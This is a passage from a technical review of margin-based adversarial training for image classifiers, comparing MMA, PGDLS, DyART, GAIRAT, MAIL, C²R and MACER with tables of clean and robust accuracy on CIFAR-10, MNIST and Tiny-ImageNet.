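Most margins were close to zero at the start, and both methods raised the average. Under PGD-2.5, some margins grew beyond 2.5, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the lower-bound case of the theorem. This suggests that lowering the loss inside the radius often pushes back a boundary outside it. But other margins stayed near zero throughout. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under PGD-2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA-3.0. Ding and colleagues conclude that PGD training "gives up" on hard examples, while MMA continues to optimise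 their margins.

The gap of 17.4 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in sampling 500 images, but it may mostly reflect a difference in clean accuracy. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, so both shares include every training image that the network gets wrong. Clean error on test images was 34.8% for PGD-2.5 and 17.9% for MMA-3.0, a difference of 16.9 points. The comparison with the gap is only rough, because training error is usually somewhat lower than test error. Still, many of the near-zero margins probably belong to images that the network misclassified without any attack.

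The radius of 2.5 was also the largest of the five that Ding and colleagues tried in this setting. A fairer comparison pairs networks with similar clean accuracy. The table gives the L2 distances that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-0.5 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 89.2 |
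| MMA-1.0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 88.4 |
| PGD-1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 83.8 |
| MMA-2.0 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 84.2 |
| MMA-3.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 81.2 |
| PGD-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 65.2 |

PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0 have almost the same distribution of test margins, and the lower quartile is slightly higher for PGD-1.0. A well-chosen fixed radius therefore gave margins as good as MMA's, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. PGD-2.5 has the largest mean margin, the quantity MMA is meant to maximise, but it misclassifies over a third of the images.

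MMA is less sensitive to its hyperparameter, which is the stronger argument for it here. Raising MMA's margin ceiling from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points, while raising the PGD training radius from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered it by 24 points.

MMA did better on MNIST. MMA-4.0 had a mean distance of 2.67, compared with 2.32 for PGD-2.0, at almost equal clean accuracy (98.5% and 98.6%). The lower quartiles were nearly identical, at 1.86 and 1.85, but the upper quartile was 3.52 for MMA and 2.82 for PGD. So the gain came mainly from digits that were already far from the boundary, which does not fit the claim that MMA mainly benefits the hard examples.

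All these distances are upper bounds on the margins, and the attacks may overestimate the margins of some networks more than others. At an L2 radius of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, adding attacks transferred from other networks reduced the accuracy of MMA-3.0 from 12.5% to 8.7%, but reduced the accuracy of PGD-2.5 only from 17.5% to 17.3%. White-box attacks alone therefore probably overestimate the robustness of the MMA network more than that of the PGD network.

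### Why some margins stay small

Ding and colleagues call examples with small margins "hard data", but a margin's size does not show why it is small. The image may be mislabelled, ambiguous, or a correctly labelled but unusual member of its class. Its margin may also be small because of other examples, since enlarging one margin can shrink another, as Brooks and colleagues note in describing DyART, a later method.

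The cause matters because a larger margin is not always desirable. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a dog and the network has learned that label, enlarging the margin around the picture enlarges the region where the network gives the wrong answer. MMA does this because it cannot distinguish mislabelled images from difficult ones.

The reported shares correspond to 189 images with a near-zero margin under PGD-2.5 and 102 under MMA-3.0. Assuming that both networks were tested on the same 500 images, at least 87 images with a near-zero margin under PGD had a larger one under MMA, so this architecture was able to fit them. For the others, a first step would be to check the labels by hand, because the margins alone do not show whether a label is correct.

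### Collapse at large radii

The theorem suggests that training should start with a small radius $\epsilon$ and increase it, so that $\epsilon$ does not exceed the margins early on. Ding and colleagues tested this with PGD with linear scaling (PGDLS), which raises the radius from 0 to its final value over the first 50 epochs, about a third of the training time on CIFAR-10.

The table compares PGDLS with ordinary PGD training in L-infinity. Robust accuracy is measured at each network's own training radius, using both white-box and transferred perturbations. All values are percentages.

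| Radius (× 1/255) | PGD, clean | PGDLS, clean | PGD, robust | PGDLS, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.1 | 85.6 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| 16 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 61.1 | 65.8 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 28 | 10.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

At a radius of 24/255, PGD training collapses, while PGDLS still produces a usable classifier. Ding and colleagues take this as confirmation of their analysis, but the theorem does not explain why the collapse begins between 20/255 and 24/255. An untrained network's margins are close to zero, so even a radius of 8/255 exceeds nearly all of them at the start, yet PGD training works well at that radius.

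Another possible explanation for the collapse, suggested by the robust accuracies, is that predicting a constant was an easy way to satisfy the training objective. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, because no perturbation changes its prediction. From 24/255 upwards, the PGDLS networks do no better than this at their own training radius, so the collapsed networks were no worse by that measure. PGDLS preserved clean accuracy and robustness to smaller changes, such as 41.1% accuracy at 8/255, but it did not make the network robust at 24/255.

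The MNIST result is better evidence that the schedule itself helps. PGD training at an L-infinity radius of 0.45 collapsed to 11.35% accuracy at every attack radius tested, which is the share of 1s in the test set. The PGDLS network had 98.9% clean accuracy and classified 87.3% of digits correctly under attack at 0.4, so a robust solution existed that training at the full radius from the start failed to find. MMA reached 99.0% clean accuracy and 85.2% under the same attack, so setting the radius separately for each example brought no extra benefit. Ding and colleagues suspect that the task is easy enough for one shared schedule to suffice.

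Increasing the training radius on a schedule does not solve the problem of near-zero margins, because every example still ends up with the same large radius. On CIFAR-10 in L2, PGDLS with a final radius of 2.5 and PGD-2.5 both had a mean distance of 1.19 and a lower quartile of zero.

Later work gives mixed support for increasing the radius during training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) studies adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary pretrained networks. Stronger perturbations delay the start of adaptation to the new task, and the paper proposes a radius schedule to reduce the resulting drop in performance. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains video anomaly detectors, raised the radius linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255 and found no significant improvement over a fixed radius. In that task, training at a fixed 1/255 was already unstable and harmed clean performance.

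A large radius can cause another failure in fast adversarial training, which replaces PGD with an attack that takes less compute. *SORA* (2026) compares several such methods on CIFAR-10. At a training radius of 16/255, a network trained with MultiGrad had 74.9% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while one trained with N-FGSM had 61.2% and 29.2%. The MultiGrad result is typical of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the training attack but not to a stronger one. The theorem does not apply here because training lowers the loss at the points the training attack finds without lowering the worst loss in the ball.

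### Boundary distances measured in 2026

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far adversarial training moves the boundary. They compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at an L2 radius of 0.5. For each of 100 test images that both networks classified correctly, ten per class, they used a constrained optimiser to search for the shortest successful perturbation.

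They report the results as accuracies. Dividing by each network's clean accuracy gives the share of the 100 images whose nearest known boundary point lay beyond a given distance:

| L2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% |

Training at a single radius produced a wide range of margins. Among images that the network classified correctly without an attack, 28% had margins smaller than the training radius, and 40% appeared to have margins more than twice that radius. The theorem does not guarantee margins that large, but they are consistent with the large margins in the PGD-2.5 experiment. The search was approximate, so the true distances may be shorter.

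Paiton and colleagues then looked for further boundary points, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the ordinary network, the tenth perturbation was still no longer than 0.25 for 89% of the images, so the boundary was close in many independent directions. In the adversarially trained network, the share of images with a perturbation no longer than 1 fell from 60% for the first perturbation to 19% for the tenth.

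MMA trains on one boundary point per example at a time. If an update moved only the part of the boundary around that point away from the example, the margin could grow only until another part became the nearest, which in an ordinary network would happen almost immediately. But a change in the weights usually moves many parts of the boundary together, which may be why training on single points works.

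Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter near the images. To measure the boundary's curvature, Paiton and colleagues used networks with smooth activations instead of ReLUs. The training method affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the images much more than the architecture did. The much larger WideResNet-70-16 had boundary distances similar to the ResNet-50's after ordinary training, but larger ones after adversarial training. Each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single training run, although repeated runs on MNIST varied little. The study did not include networks trained with MMA, so it does not show whether adapting the radius to each example would narrow the spread of margins.

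## Later methods of enlarging margins

MMA's theory covers one example at a time, so a step that enlarges one margin may shrink another. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens during adversarial training and designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to reduce it. Other methods keep a fixed radius but concentrate on the examples that seem closest to the boundary. MACER enlarges a margin that it can also certify.

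### The speed of the decision boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous movement of the weights, $\theta(t)$, at a velocity $\theta'(t)$. The speed of the decision boundary relative to an example is the rate at which the example's margin changes. It is positive when the boundary moves away from the example and negative when it approaches. By the chain rule and the margin gradient from the section on MMA,

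$$s(x,t) = \frac{d}{dt}\, d_{\theta(t)}(x,y) = \frac{\left\langle \nabla_\theta m(\hat x, y),\, \theta'(t) \right\rangle}{\left\| \nabla_x m(\hat x, y) \right\|_q},$$

where $\hat x$ is the boundary point closest to $x$. The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the logit margin at $\hat x$. The denominator converts this into a distance, so the same rise moves the boundary further where the logit margin is flatter.

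In the L-infinity case, some pixels at the closest boundary point have changed by the maximum amount and the others by less. The logit margin must have zero slope in the others, because otherwise changing them further would allow a smaller maximum. When the boundary moves, the pixels at the maximum all change at the same rate $s$. The logit margin at $\hat x$ must stay at zero, so the rise caused by the new weights must equal $s$ times the sum of the absolute slopes in those pixels. Because the other slopes are zero, that sum is the L1 norm of the whole gradient, which gives the formula with $q = 1$.

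The linear classifier with $w = (3,4)$ and $b = -5$ shows how enlarging one example's margin can shrink another's. The example at $(3,4)$ has an L2 margin of 4, and an example of the other class at the origin has a margin of 1. If an update raises $b$ at rate 1, the boundary moves away from the first example and towards the second at speed $1/5$. No classifier can enlarge both margins, because the points are 5 apart and the margins already add up to 5, but this update enlarges the larger margin and shrinks the smaller one.

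Xu and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are in two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training (85% clean accuracy and no robustness), and the other had adversarial training (75% clean accuracy and 42% under a 20-step PGD attack). They computed one step of adversarial training at 8/255 on a batch of images, and then the boundary's speed relative to each correctly classified image in that batch. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was training on those images.

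They found the boundary points with the fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, which repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary while staying close to the original image. After 100 iterations, about 85% of the points passed their tests for a locally closest point, and they used only those. The speeds are therefore fairly reliable local measurements, but they are instantaneous rates, and the percentages count a slight movement of the boundary towards an image the same as a large one. In a longer experiment, the share of negative speeds fell during training but never reached zero.

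### The DyART loss

DyART trains on the input margins of correctly classified examples, up to a threshold $r_0$, and gives smaller margins priority. The cost of a margin $d$ is

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha d} \quad \text{if } d < r_0, \qquad h(d) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

Below the threshold, the slope of $h$ is $-e^{-\alpha d}$, so each margin's gradient has weight $e^{-\alpha d}$. For a small step to lower the total cost, the weighted sum of the speeds, $\sum_i e^{-\alpha d_i} s_i$, must be positive. Some speeds can still be negative, but those with large weights are harder to offset.

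The earlier example with a lone point at 0 and three points of the other class at 2, 3 and 4 shows the effect. With equal weights, the objective pushes the threshold towards the lone point. With the exponential cost, and ignoring $r_0$, the best threshold depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Best threshold | Smallest margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

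At $\alpha = 3$, the result is almost the same as the value of 1 that a hard-margin support vector machine would give. But the effect depends on $\alpha$ multiplied by the size of the margins. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$ with $r_0 = 16/255 \approx 0.063$, so the weights fall only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, which gives smaller margins very mild priority.

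Finding the exact closest boundary point is too slow for training, because each FAB iteration needs a backward pass for every class. DyART therefore uses a soft boundary, where

$$m_\beta(x,y) = f_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\beta f_j(x)}$$

equals zero. One backward pass per iteration is then enough, whatever the number of classes. MMA's soft logit margin is the case $\beta = 1$, with the sign reversed. On the soft boundary, the true logit margin lies between 0 and $\log(K-1)/\beta$. For ten classes, that is at most 2.2 for MMA and 0.44 for DyART, which uses $\beta = 5$.

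Xu and colleagues conclude that increasing the soft margin, which is the distance to the soft boundary, will also increase the true margin. This does not strictly follow, because scaling up the logits can increase the soft margin alone, as it can in MMA, though the higher $\beta$ reduces the possible increase.

The full loss adds the cost of the soft margins $d_\beta$ to cross-entropy on the clean images:

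$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \mathrm{CE}(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i:\, m_\beta(x_i,y_i) > 0} h\left(d_\beta(x_i,y_i)\right).$$

Its gradient includes the factor $1/\|\nabla_x m_\beta\|_q$ at each boundary point, which MMA leaves out. Examples on the wrong side of the soft boundary contribute only cross-entropy to the loss, so the method starts with ten epochs of ordinary training to get most images onto the right side. This stage needs a fairly high learning rate; when Xu and colleagues used 0.001, the later margin training sometimes failed.

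During training, DyART runs 20 FAB iterations and keeps only the points that pass two checks. The logit margin at the point must be near zero, and the margin's gradient must point back towards the original image in over 90% of the pixels that have changed by the maximum amount. About 95% of the points pass. DyART skips a third check, that the gradient is close to zero in the remaining pixels, because it would need far more iterations. Many of the accepted points are therefore probably not the closest boundary points, and their distances are too large.

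### DyART under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues tested DyART against L-infinity attacks with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 they trained a WideResNet-28-10, which is much larger than a ResNet-18. Their seven baselines included fixed-radius adversarial training, MMA, and TRADES, which adds a penalty on the difference between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last row is for a variant of DyART with $\alpha = 0$, which gives equal weight to every margin below the threshold.

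| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed radius | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| DyART, equal weights | 85.10 | 71.67 | 54.78 | 21.55 |

At 8/255, DyART has the highest robust accuracy of the eight methods, but it is only 0.4 points above TRADES. Xu and colleagues list twelve DyART settings for this network and one for each baseline, so more tuning could account for the gap. DyART's 2.6-point advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy, at similar robustness, is more convincing. DyART also beats fixed-radius training at every radius tested while losing only 0.1 points of clean accuracy.

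DyART's lead of more than 10 points over MMA is much too large to come from tuning alone. The priority for small margins cannot explain it either, since the variant without that priority does equally well. The threshold also matters little here, as DyART still reached 53.5% with $r_0 = 32/255$, the ceiling that the MMA baseline used. With equal weights, DyART's margin term has the same slope as MMA's hinge, so the two methods share an objective and differ in how they implement it. DyART weights the gradients correctly, uses a tighter soft boundary and a different search, and discards doubtful boundary points, but no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

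Changing $\alpha$ mainly shifts robustness between radii. Raising it from 3 to 8 increased accuracy at 4/255 from 71.7% to 72.3% and lowered it at 8/255 from 54.7% to 53.9%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction expected from prioritising small margins.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a ResNet-18 trained with DyART reached 18.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 16.5% for fixed-radius training and 17.8% for MART, the best baseline. Extra data helped far more than the choice of loss. With 10 million generated images, the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 63.9% robust and 93.7% clean.

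The search for boundary points makes DyART slow. On a ResNet-18, one training step took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for adversarial training with ten PGD steps and 46 for ordinary training. But in the normally trained network from the speed experiment, a DyART step shrank the margins of fewer of the images closest to the boundary, 15.3% compared with 29.2% for a step of adversarial training.

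### Which components matter

DyART can be seen as the first-order margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues with several additions. Brooks and colleagues started from that loss and made the additions one at a time. They trained a VGG-16, a smaller and older network, on CIFAR-10, and simplified the original loss by using only the strongest competing class and the input layer. They tested each network at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version of each network that did best under APGD-CE.

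| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first and exponential cost | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

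Brooks and colleagues conclude that a period of ordinary training and a heavier penalty on small margins are both very beneficial. The APGD-CE column supports this, but the AutoAttack column does not. The variant with the exponential loss appears to withstand APGD-CE on almost half of the images, but AutoAttack succeeds on nearly all of the images, so the variant's true margins must almost always be below 8/255. The additions made APGD-CE fail on many images without moving the decision boundary far enough from them, much as logit pairing did.

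Only DyART was robust under both attacks. Brooks and colleagues suspect that its more accurate margin gradients are the reason. This is plausible because training follows the gradient of the distance, so a better estimate of the distance helps little if its gradient is wrong. But they did not test the correct gradient on its own. The last step in the table, from the variant with FAB and a soft boundary to DyART, also adds the exponential cost and the initial training.

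The same failure occurred with DyART. Among the networks that Brooks and colleagues trained with it, the one with the highest clean accuracy (84.9%) scored 18.8% under APGD-CE but 0.01% under AutoAttack. The robust one had 16 points lower clean accuracy than with ordinary training, a much larger drop than in the WideResNet experiment. Choosing networks by their APGD-CE score may also have favoured those whose robustness this attack overestimates.

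### Weighting examples at a fixed radius

It takes less computation to favour vulnerable examples by keeping fixed-radius adversarial training and changing only the weight of each example. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced one such method, GAIRAT. It is based on the premise that even large networks cannot fit all the adversarial examples in the training set, so training should focus the limited capacity on images near the boundary.

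GAIRAT estimates the distance to the boundary by counting PGD steps. If the attack takes $K$ steps and the network still classifies the image correctly at $\kappa$ of them, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - \frac{2\kappa}{K}\right)\right)\right),$$

where the user chooses $\lambda$. The method rescales the weights within each batch and multiplies the adversarial losses by them. Images that the network gets wrong without any attack have $\kappa = 0$ and receive the largest weight. In the first part of training all weights are equal, because the boundary is not yet meaningful.

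The weight falls steeply as $\kappa$ increases. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, it is almost 1 at $\kappa = 0$, about 0.88 at 4, 0.12 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. An image that withstands all ten steps therefore has almost no influence on the update. This can be harmful because a failed attack does not show that the image's margin is large.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, describe an image on which PGD stopped making progress at step 14 and had still not succeeded after 50 steps, so the step count marked the image as safe. A version of the attack with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at step 15. They also found that some images with the maximum count were near the boundary. GAIRAT was more robust than plain adversarial training under a 100-step PGD attack, but much less robust under the Carlini–Wagner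 attack.

Their own method, MAIL, replaces the step count with a probabilistic margin, the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x).$$

The probabilistic margin (PM) can be computed on the clean image or on its adversarial version. A third variant measures how far the attack lowers the probability of the true class. Each image's weight is $1/(1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - b)})$. The weight is one half when PM equals $b$, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it falls as the margin grows. With $\gamma = 5$ and $b = 0$, an image with a probabilistic margin of 0.8 has weight 0.018, and one with a margin of −0.5 has weight 0.92.

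The probabilistic margin is continuous and does not depend on the number of steps an attack took, but it measures a gap between outputs, not the distance to the decision boundary. With two classes it equals $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin, so two images with a logit margin of 2 both have a probabilistic margin of 0.76. Yet if the logit margin falls by 1 per unit of distance for one image and by 20 for the other, the first-order estimate puts their distances from the boundary at 2 and 0.1. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) adds that the class with the smallest margin is not always the one the attack reaches.

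Xu and colleagues tested both methods with AutoAttack on the WideResNet-28-10. They combined MAIL with TRADES because this worked better than combining it with plain adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy (%) at 8/255 for the original network, which uses batch normalisation, and for a version with group normalisation, which normalises each example independently of the rest of the batch.

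| Training | Batch normalisation | Group normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed radius | 53.20 | 46.27 |
| GAIRAT | 38.16 | 37.77 |
| TRADES | 54.28 | 49.29 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 50.14 | 48.64 |

In all four comparisons, the weighted method is less robust than its unweighted counterpart. GAIRAT loses 15 points in the first network and 8.5 in the second. MAIL loses 4.1 points in the first and 0.7 in the second, so its effect depends more on the network. GAIRAT's losses fit Wang and colleagues' objection that training neglects the images that withstand PGD, and that a different attack then finds errors near them.

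Both methods lower the worst loss within 8/255 rather than enlarging the input margin directly, so the theorem about fixed-radius training still applies to each example. The weights only change which examples contribute most to the update.

### The smallest robust margin in dataset distillation

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, apply a similar idea to dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. They define the robust margin of an example as the lowest logit margin within a fixed radius:

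$$\underline{m}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} m(x + \delta, y).$$

It is positive exactly when the input margin exceeds $\epsilon$, but it is measured in the same units as the logits, so scaling up the logits increases its size.

They argue that distillation should concentrate on the examples with the smallest robust margins. For the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - \underline{m})$, the example with the smallest robust margin has the largest loss, so lowering the worst loss is the same as raising the minimum margin. This is correct, but it does not support their further claim that the minimum governs the robust error, which is the share of examples with $\underline{m} \le 0$. If one example in a hundred has a robust margin of −5 and the rest have 0.1, the robust error is 1%. If every example has a margin of −0.1 instead, the minimum rises from −5 to −0.1, but the robust error rises to 100%.

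In practice, C²R is less extreme than maximising the minimum margin. It estimates each example's robust margin with a short attack, sorts the examples from the smallest margin to the largest, and trains on them in that order. The ordering adds no term to the loss. A separate contrastive loss pulls the features of an image towards those of its adversarial version and of other images in its class, and pushes them away from those of other classes.

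To save time, the attack starts from the perturbation it found for the same image last time. If that no longer works as well, it computes one gradient and tries two or three step sizes. This made distillation 1.4 times as fast as it was with multi-step PGD and lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic images per class and a radius of only 2/255, average accuracy over the attacks was 24.8% without either component. Sorting alone raised it to 26.7%, the contrastive loss alone to 26.0%, and both together to 28.4%. The advantage of the whole method, C²R, nearly disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger test. At the same radius, C²R reached 19.0%, against 18.5% for D⁴M, a distillation method that does not optimise for robustness. At 4/255, D⁴M was ahead, with 5.1% against 2.3%.

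### MACER and the certified radius

All these methods estimate closeness to the boundary from an attack or a network output, and none guarantees a margin. MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead maximises the certified radius of a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's predictions over many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. Let $p_j(x)$ be the average probability of class $j$ when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier chooses the class with the highest $p_j(x)$.

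Smoothing limits how fast these averages can change. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any network, however steep, $\Phi^{-1}(p_j(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of L2 distance. The gap between two such values therefore shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit, and the decision cannot change within the radius

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(p_y(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\left(\max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)\right) \right).$$

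Like the Lipschitz guarantees earlier in the report, this guarantee is a gap between scores divided by a bound on the gap's slope. Here the noise sets the bound, so training only has to enlarge the gap. Rescaling the network's logits can change the averages, but the guarantee still holds.

For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and average probabilities of 0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for its strongest competitor, the certified L2 radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this implies a certified L-infinity radius of $0.64/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.012$, or about 3/255.

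MACER adds a hinge loss on this radius to the cross-entropy of the smoothed classifier. Like MMA, it applies the margin term only to correctly classified examples and stops enlarging the margin once it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling also bounds the gradients, which would otherwise grow without limit because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ does so as $p$ approaches 1. Training estimates the averages from several noisy copies of each image and needs no attack.

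The radius computed during training is only an estimate, since it comes from a few noisy copies of each image. A certificate requires many more noisy copies after training, and it holds only with a chosen high probability. It covers only the smoothed classifier, which must process many noisy copies of an image to classify it.
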